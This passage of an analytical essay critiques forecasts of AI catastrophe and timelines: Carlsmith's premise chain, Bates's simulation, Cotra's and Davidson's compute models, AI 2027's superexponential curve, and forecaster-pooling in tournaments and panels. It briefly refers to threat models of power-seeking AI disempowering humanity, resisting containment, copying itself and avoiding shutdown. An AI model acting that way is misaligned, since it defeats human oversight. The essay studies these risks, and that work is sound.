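The same people gave both sets of answers and may have kept them consistent. Both figures also use an average that gives extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%. With ordinary averages, the steps multiply to less than 10%.

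### Routes the chain leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises covers only the scenarios in which every premise is true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second premise requires. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimate a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also excludes catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI they still control. Lifland, one of the reviewers, gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% for an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way.

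In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland also argues that the framing lowers estimates because it focuses on how catastrophe might happen rather than on what it would take to reach a safe state. Soares shows how much this can matter with a chain of conditions for survival. In this chain, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and the research community handles it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers, but they look as moderate as Carlsmith's and produce an estimate of catastrophe 15 times as high.

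Carlsmith replies that survival doesn't strictly require all three. For instance, a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. His own later premises are harder to avoid, since any scenario in which AI disempowers humanity has to include the disempowerment. He doubts that the routes he left out account for anything close to half of the total risk. If he is right, including them would less than double his 5% estimate.

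Counting extra routes to catastrophe can make an estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. Six independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 47% chance that at least one happens. If several of the six are the same route under different names, the figure is much lower. An auditor should therefore ask whether the outcome needs every step in a chain, and whether the routes in a list are separate.

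### How Bates got 1.6%

Bates argues that the usual estimates are too high because forecasters multiply their best guess for each step and ignore how unsure they are about it. To include that uncertainty, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. A computer picks one survey respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplies the answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. Each result stands for a world we might be living in. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of all the results, calculated on the odds.

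The example of the careless and careful industries shows why the results bunch at the low end. Suppose the computer picks 90% or 10% at random for each of two steps. The four equally likely products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their mean is 25%, but three of the four are 9% or lower. One low answer keeps the product low however high the other answers are, because no probability exceeds 100%. Bates is right that this happens and that people find it unintuitive.

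The probability of catastrophe may not be close to the typical result. If 100 planets were spread evenly over those four worlds, about 25 would suffer a catastrophe, so someone who doesn't know which world they live in should say 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 13%. Bates's results have the same problem. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, which is already more than 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the simulated results was 9.65%.

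In fact, this kind of simulation can't lower the mean at all. When the computer picks each step's answer independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means:

$$E[p_1p_2\cdots p_6]=E[p_1]\,E[p_2]\cdots E[p_6]$$

Being unsure about every step is therefore not by itself a reason to give catastrophe a lower probability. Bates concedes that readers might prefer a different average and cares more about the spread of results. Some people defend geometric means for combining forecasts from different people, but these 5,000 results aren't forecasts that anyone made, because each one combines different people's estimates for different steps.

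That mixing is also a problem because people who are pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others. Kokotajlo, for example, gave at least 75% to each of Carlsmith's six premises. In the two-step example, the mean is 41% when both answers come from the same world and 25% when they are picked separately. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

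The spread can still help someone decide what to do. A 10% risk might mean that every plausible world is moderately dangerous, or that most are safe and a few are terrible. In the second case, it would be very valuable to find out which kind we live in. Bates suggests starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. The survey's self-described experts gave such an AI a 76% chance of succeeding, compared with 57% among all respondents, and this difference accounts for most of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates.

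## Timeline models and their sensitivity to single inputs

A timeline model estimates a date from a few measured trends and a good deal of judgment. Readers can tell how far to trust the date only if the modellers show their inputs, give a range for each uncertain one, and report which inputs affect the result most. Identifying those inputs requires a sensitivity analysis, which involves changing one input at a time and measuring how much the date moves. Sarma and colleagues want influential AI models to be scrutinized as climate models are, with outsiders challenging the main assumptions, publishing sensitivity analyses and comparing predictions with outcomes.

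The best-known early model, Ajeya Cotra's from 2020, can already be partly checked against outcomes. Nobody has built the kind of AI whose arrival she tried to predict, but there are now six years of data on the trends she used.

### From brains to a date

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, powerful enough to remake society. Her calculation has five steps:

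1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that number.
3. Estimate how quickly the price of an operation will fall.
4. Estimate how much the biggest spenders will pay for one training run.
5. Find the year in which the operations they can afford catch up with the operations they need.

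Cotra spent most of her time on the first step, using six comparisons with biology that she called anchors:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations needed in 2020 (median) | Most that better algorithms could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes during childhood | 10²⁸ | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from quick tasks | 10³¹ | 100-fold |
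| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from longer tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from very long tasks | 10³⁸ | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems computed while humans evolved | 10⁴¹ | 100,000-fold |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A longer horizon means that the network has to do more work before it can learn whether it did well, so training takes more operations.)

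Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the six anchors and, as Epoch AI explains, reserved 10% in case all of them were far too low. The combined estimate gave appreciable probability to anything between 10²⁴ and 10⁵⁰ operations, compared with about 10²³ for GPT-3.

Cotra made single best guesses for the other inputs. She guessed that the price of an operation would halve about every 2.5 years for the next 50 years, and that the number of operations needed would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* gives the resulting median date as about 2052.

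Cotra (2020) was very open about her inputs in *Draft report on AI timelines*. She warned readers to expect errors, published the model as Python code, and linked it to a platform where they could see other people's forecasts for the same inputs. But she gave a range only for the first step, so the final probabilities don't reflect her uncertainty about the other three.

### What one growth rate did to the answer

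In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compares the model's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. The comparison uses *effective compute*, the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices. She had not accounted for training runs getting longer, which made some difference, but her biggest error was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the rate in the later data was 200%.

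The 30% came mainly from one paper. It measured the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that the number had fallen 44-fold by 2019, which is a halving every 16 months, or an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research found that measured progress is about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. So she adjusted the rate in the wrong direction, and even the unadjusted figure would have been much too low.

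A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10³⁵ operations, twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than GPT-3, and that effective compute grows by a constant factor $g$ every year. The gap then closes in

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} g}\ \text{years}$$

which is about 22 years for $g=3.6$ and 12 years for $g=10.7$. Counting from 2020, that is 2042 or 2032. (Cotra's own date is later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow once spending approached what the economy could bear.) The same formula gives a rough sensitivity analysis:

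| Change to the simplified model | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Ten times fewer operations needed | 3.6-fold | 20 | 2040 |
| Requirement from the short-horizon anchor (10³¹) | 3.6-fold | 14 | 2034 |
| Later data for physical compute only | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Later data for algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Later data for both | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

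A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two years, while correcting the rate of algorithmic progress moves it by about nine. Alexander concludes that the long arguments over the anchors hardly mattered. He points out that the high and low anchors cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. This holds for the average, but someone who trusted only the short-horizon anchor would have got 2034 without changing the growth rate.

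Changing one input at a time could also have hidden the problem. Cotra capped the savings from better algorithms at a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor, the one closest to the simplified model's requirement. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they reach that cap in a little over six years, and growth in physical compute has to cover the other nine orders of magnitude, which takes 20 years at the pace she expected. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress but keeping the cap therefore moves the simplified model's date only from 2042 to 2040. A modeller who tried this might have concluded that algorithmic progress was unimportant.

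### Whether the method failed or only one input

Several people had found faults in the model years earlier. Alexander's retrospective credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with noticing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and that she had admitted spending less time on this input than on any other. Nostalgebraist didn't blame her for admitting it, but complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. This was an aside to the main objection, which was that the model merely repackaged Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. That objection hasn't mattered much so far, because chip prices fell about as fast as Cotra expected.

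Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also called her model overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes the same criticism but argues for a later date, because its author expected chip prices to fall more slowly. One reader replied that extra uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. The reader had the stronger argument, because Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast at the time Alexander wrote.

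People could have tested some of these inputs without waiting for transformative AI. The 2022 forecasting tournament asked about chip prices, spending on the largest training runs and algorithmic efficiency, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* matches those questions to Cotra's inputs. Of the inputs covered, disagreement about spending growth changed the date most. These questions are a much better check than the arrival date because they resolve within a few years.

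Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this kind of estimate altogether because he didn't trust the biological anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. In an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy, reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he predicted that two years before the end of the world, someone would publish another biologically inspired estimate that put AGI 30 years away.

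The history of such estimates partly supports him. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the computing power of the brain to predict AGI by 2010, then moved the date to 2040 eleven years later. But Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used much the same method in about 2000 and predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which few people now find absurd.

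Alexander argues that the method held up and one input was wrong. No new approach has replaced deep learning, and he considers the "reasoning" models that arrived in 2024, which do more computation before answering, too small a change to count as one. Critics of his retrospective disagree, saying that reasoning models sped up progress in a way Cotra hadn't modelled, which is the kind of surprise Yudkowsky warned about. Alexander grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before the 2050s, but not that his reason was correct.

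Another criticism, which is harder to answer, is that people may simply choose inputs that match what they already believe. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic raised this objection in reply, because the same spreadsheet could produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo thinks that working with the model changed his mind, but he accepts that intuition still plays a central role.

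Alexander's evidence supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. The growth rates can be checked against what happened, so we know that Cotra got one badly wrong. His only evidence for the corrected date is that it matches what forecasters now expect, and they could be wrong too. The model's structure was useful because it helped people see what to measure, and an error in a published growth rate is easy to find and fix. But her probabilities for particular dates deserved much less trust than their precision suggested.

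At least one anchor input also rested partly on comparisons that did not depend on how good AI algorithms were, a problem that growth data could not reveal. To decide how much computation a brain-sized network would need, Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, noticed that she based this partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, although AI algorithms improved enormously in between.

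Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms but values the method for ruling out extreme answers. The model does seem to have been good evidence against the view that AI was centuries away. It worked less well as an early bound, because Cotra gave very little probability to dates that many forecasters now consider likely.

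### Davidson's feedback loop and a second decisive input

Cotra's model leaves out the help AI could give in building better AI. Davidson (2023) added it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. As AI automates more tasks, it contributes to research on chips and algorithms, which makes the next AI more capable. Davidson estimated that an AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do a fifth of them, and simulated how long the world would take to cross that gap. According to Alexander, the change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

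Epoch AI coded the model and built a website, described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where anyone can change its inputs. In 2025 John Crox did so, in *Takeoff speeds update*, using newer data. Davidson's original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Crox replaced this with 12-fold. (These rates are even further apart than Alexander's. In the simplified model they would close the twelve-order gap in 30 years and 11 years.)

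Crox also lowered the effective compute needed for full automation, which Davidson had set at 10³⁶ operations. Crox reasoned that the best AI of 2024, trained with about 10²⁷ operations, could already do around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% automation would take about six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so AI already at 2.5% should need only about 2 × 10³² operations to reach 100%.

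| Settings in Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Newer growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Alexander's retrospective reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone give late 2034. The 2030 date is Crox's average over three scenarios, each of which also sets the compute requirement below Davidson's 10³⁶. Lowering it to 2 × 10³² moves the date more than the growth data do. That requirement depends on the 2.5%, which Crox calls hard to ground in evidence. Crox suggests a range of 1% to 10% and says that a value outside it, such as 0.25% or 15%, would shift the results substantially.

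The growth rates are uncertain too. Crox notes that Epoch AI had few data points for algorithmic progress and couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data. Crox therefore ran a conservative scenario as well, in which algorithms improve by 50% a year, growth in computing power slows sharply, and full automation arrives around 2035. In the central scenario, it arrives in 2027 or 2028. In the aggressive scenario, AI can do every economic task by the end of 2026, which is now weeks away and plainly won't happen.

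Crox's update meets the standard for models better than most. It shows the effect of each change separately, and its scenarios vary the least certain inputs. But each scenario makes all its inputs optimistic or pessimistic together, so it doesn't show which input matters most, and Crox assigns the scenarios no probabilities.

### The curve in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about how AI might develop over the next few years, with a quantitative forecast of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, millions of people read, watched or heard it, including the Vice President of the United States.

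One version of the forecasting model extends a trend in *time horizons*. An AI's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the AI can complete about half the time. The modellers chose a horizon that a superhuman programmer would need, then estimated how many doublings remained and how long each would take. In one variant, every doubling takes the same time. In the superexponential variant, each takes 10% less time than the one before.

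titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, concentrates on the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes $T$ months and each later one takes 10% less, then $n$ doublings take

$$T\left(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots+0.9^{n-1}\right)=10\,T\left(1-0.9^{n}\right)\ \text{months}$$

However large $n$ is, the total never exceeds $10T$. With a first doubling of five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever it was at the start. Suppose the target is a task that takes an expert 1,000 hours:

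| Time horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12 | 60 months | 36 months |
| 15 seconds | 18 | 89 months | 42 months |
| About a thousandth of a second | 32 | 160 months | 48 months |

(The target and the five months are only illustrative.) An AI a million times less capable by this measure would reach the target just one year later. The forecast is supposed to start from measurements of what AI can do, so it is a serious fault that those measurements hardly affect the answer.

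Instead, the answer depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling is 10% quicker than the last. At 5%, the first row's 36 months would become 46, and at 15% they would become 29. Yet the modellers gave this input a single value rather than a range, much as Cotra had done with algorithmic progress.

titotal, a computational physicist, had other complaints. The variant labelled exponential wasn't really exponential, since the code added a further speed-up for AI-assisted research. A second, more elaborate version of the model, which estimates the time needed to cross a series of gaps after AI masters a set of research tasks, seemed to titotal worse than the simple one. titotal didn't object to the model's simplicity, and the critique says that 300 or so lines of code are not necessarily a bad thing.

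The AI Futures Project handled the criticism well. Eli Lifland checked titotal's draft for errors and released a revised model shortly before titotal published the critique. titotal thought the revision addressed some of the objections but that most still applied. Lifland answered that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let other people find its flaws and build something better. He wasn't sure which model titotal would use instead.

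This is a good reason to publish a flawed model, but a poor reason to rely on its predicted date. titotal objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on the model, and argued that a model first needs either a sound theoretical basis or a good match with existing data. If every available model lacks both, even the least bad one may deserve very little weight.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute over titotal's critique to how closely a model's curves have to match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match. *The practical value of flawed models*, by someone who had run the code, is more sympathetic to titotal. This user had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious, but hadn't noticed how strange the curve was. Anyone could make that change because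 the project had published the code.

Time horizons have grown faster than the old trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra explains that extrapolating the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She forecast 24 hours to allow for faster progress, and concluded a month later that this was still too low. This is evidence against assuming that the old doubling time would continue, but weaker evidence for the *AI 2027* curve, because a single switch to a shorter but constant doubling time would look much the same at first.

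METR, which measures the horizons, accepts the main theoretical argument for a superexponential curve. An AI as capable as people could presumably handle tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and growth must speed up at some point for the horizon to become infinite. But the argument doesn't determine when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. METR (2026) warns that the AI Futures Project's timeline model is highly sensitive to exactly how the growth accelerates, and that there is little data on this. The project had already replaced that model with a new version in December 2025. METR also says that it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. An AI with that horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. None of METR's tasks involve working back and forth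 with a person, so they can't show which of these is right.

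## Combining the judgments of many forecasters

Surveys, tournaments and panels have to turn many people's answers into one headline number. Forecasting researchers recommend combining independent forecasts, and this standard has better evidence than most. In Armstrong and colleagues' review, combining cut error by 15% on average. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast on resolved questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat simply extending the current trend.

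### Why averaging helps, and when it stops helping

Suppose many people estimate the same quantity, and each person's error has a standard deviation of 10 units and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the average of $n$ estimates has an error of about $10/\sqrt{n}$, or 2 units for 25 people. If any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the average is

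$$10\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 25 forecasts reduces the error only from 10 to 7.2, and averaging a million reduces it to 7.1. Averaging two independent forecasts would also reduce it to 7.1.

Nobody can measure how correlated forecasters' errors are on questions about extinction, because that would require knowing the outcomes. On the tournament's resolved questions about AI benchmarks, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and averaging their forecasts can't remove that shared error.

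### Three rules and three answers

Imagine that five forecasters put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Their mean is 15.2% and their median is 5%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability $p$ to odds of $p/(1-p)$, multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. It gives 4.0%. The rules also react very differently when one person changes their mind:

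| Rule | Original five forecasts | Lowest falls to one in a million | Highest rises to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.0% | 9.6% |

The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the five forecasts is correct but has no idea which. Its Brier score equals the average of the five individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts, so it can never do worse than that average. However, one very high forecast can account for most of the mean.

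The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently. If all five people learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, so the result is the same whether we combine the forecasts before or after the news. With the ordinary mean, updating first gives 22.3% and combining first gives 26.4%. But a single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

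The median is the safest choice when some answers may be typing errors, jokes or attempts to influence the result. The Forecasting Research Institute uses it for most of its headline figures. But the median doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are, so the forecasters at 20% and 50% could both move to 99% and it would still be 5%.

None of these rules accounts for forecasters having different evidence. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease, and two doctors each raise this to 80% after separate tests. Together the tests justify about 94%, but if both doctors read the same test, the answer is still 80%. The Good Judgment Project pushes pooled forecasts towards 0% or 100% to account for separate evidence, but this reasoning fails when forecasters have all read the same arguments.

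The choice of rule for combining forecasts can change an estimate almost fourfold. Forecasters should therefore choose the rule before they see the answers, and publish the individual forecasts so that others can try a different rule.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most thorough attempt so far to combine forecasters' judgments by having them argue with each other. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute divides them into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the two totals are probably swapped. The experts specialised in various risks, and only about 30 gave forecasts as experts on AI.

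Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, describes the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
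3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update once more.

Everyone answered the questions about catastrophes, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range ones. They also had to explain their reasoning at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

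The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used *reciprocal scoring* for questions with deadlines after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted the others' forecasts most closely scored highest. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had proposed such scores as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores on topics where feedback is slow. The hope is that people who are better at predicting the considered judgment of a well-informed group also understand the subject better.

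The final medians for AI were as follows. "Best scorers" are the fifth of each group with the highest reciprocal scores.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Best scorers among them | AI experts | Best scorers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
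| Number of forecasters | 88 | 16 | 29 or 30 | 5 |

Among both superforecasters and experts, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar suggests that if people with this skill are also more accurate in general, we should give more weight to the lower estimates. She also cautions that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts.

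The pattern could have arisen even if the high estimates were correct, because reciprocal scores measure only how well someone predicts other people's forecasts. Most people overestimate how much others agree with them. In a tournament where most estimates were low, someone who gave 20% and made this mistake would have lost more points than someone who gave 0.2%. The published paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts.

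### Why months of argument changed so little

Karger says that the median estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts at the first stage, and 0.38% and 3% by the end. The gap in percentage points fell by about half, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Persuasion may not explain even this fall in the experts' median. Karger points out that other things were happening at the time, including growing attention to AI safety. The discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Unless both medians cover the same people, their median could have fallen because some of the more worried experts dropped out.

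Some participants blame the format. One doubted that such a complicated subject could be discussed properly in comment threads and wanted to set up calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback, had forgotten the details by then, and never got to know the team, about a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames. Discussions also didn't get far when, as Karger recalls, experts based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and superforecasters replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

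Karger and colleagues' explanation is less flattering. They suggest that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to get an embarrassing score. As evidence, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

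A difference in timelines explains a little of the gap. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and about 20 AI experts answered further questions. The superforecasters' median for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.225%, and the experts' was 2%. When the organisers told them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, and asked about extinction without specifying the cause, the superforecasters put it at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and the experts at 6% and 7%. The gap shrank from about ninefold to sixfold under that assumption, and to little more than twofold with the 2200 deadline.

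### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 were "concerned". The concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI risk.

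The sceptical and concerned participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left a large, rich population alive wouldn't count. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

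The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The fall was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

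Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

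The effect is small mainly because the sceptics thought METR was very unlikely to make a positive finding. According to Karger, they gave it a chance of about 1%, but said it would raise their estimated probability of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Their estimate would still be far below the other group's.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Much of their apparent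 dispute over whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These disagreements reflected a deeper one over base rates and chains of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases where a more intelligent species arrived and others died out. The concerned group was also readier to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, likewise finds that the two sides differ mainly in their predictions and their beliefs about causes, and much less in their moral views. Rosenberg and colleagues found little evidence due by 2030 that would settle the dispute,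 though evidence ought to settle differences of this kind more easily than moral ones.

### The expert panel

LEAP surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public each month, without trying to make them agree. The experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The surveys will continue for three years.

Asking the same people again separates changes of opinion from changes in who answers. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about where AI will rank by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale of technological importance. Electricity is at level 8 on the scale and the rise of humans at level 10. The Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from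 7.50 to 7.89.

The superforecasters on this panel are no longer the more sceptical group on every question. Their median year for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. In the risk survey of May and June 2026, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, they put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters may have changed their minds since 2022, but the expert groups also differ, because LEAP invites a much wider range of experts than the AI specialists in the tournament. The gap between experts and superforecasters therefore depends partly on whom the organisers count as an expert.

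In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The 10% is part of a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The tenth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits. Panelists associated rapid progress with a ten-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that can't currently be eradicated.

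LEAP's median forecasts show neither the uncertainty each expert expresses nor the disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that each accounts for about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts.

People can also agree on a date and disagree about what it means. In February 2026 the Institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecaster score on its ForecastBench test by 2028, and called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes their written explanations, in which many argued that an early win would prove little. The test includes many questions about weather, sport and financial data, and if enough AI systems take it, one will eventually beat the score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'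 services, so it has a reason to prefer this reading, but the explanations support it.

### How independent the forecasters are

People choose whether to take part in these exercises. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't enter the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real. Their absence makes the superforecasters' median too high. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts also stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks, which would make the experts' median too low. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so they can't be assumed to cancel.

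Shared social circles are a bigger concern. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the adversarial collaboration, friends and colleagues in that movement referred every member of the concerned group, while most of the sceptics came from the superforecasters' own community. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Deferring to well-informed peers is sensible, but if ten people each adjust their estimates to match the other nine, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten separate judgments.

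Forecasters also draw on the same sources. Two experts who both rely on Ord's book in effect contribute one opinion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps AI safety arguments are good and persuade those who read them, or perhaps worried people are more likely to read them. Either way, if the arguments are wrong, their readers are likely to make the same mistakes.

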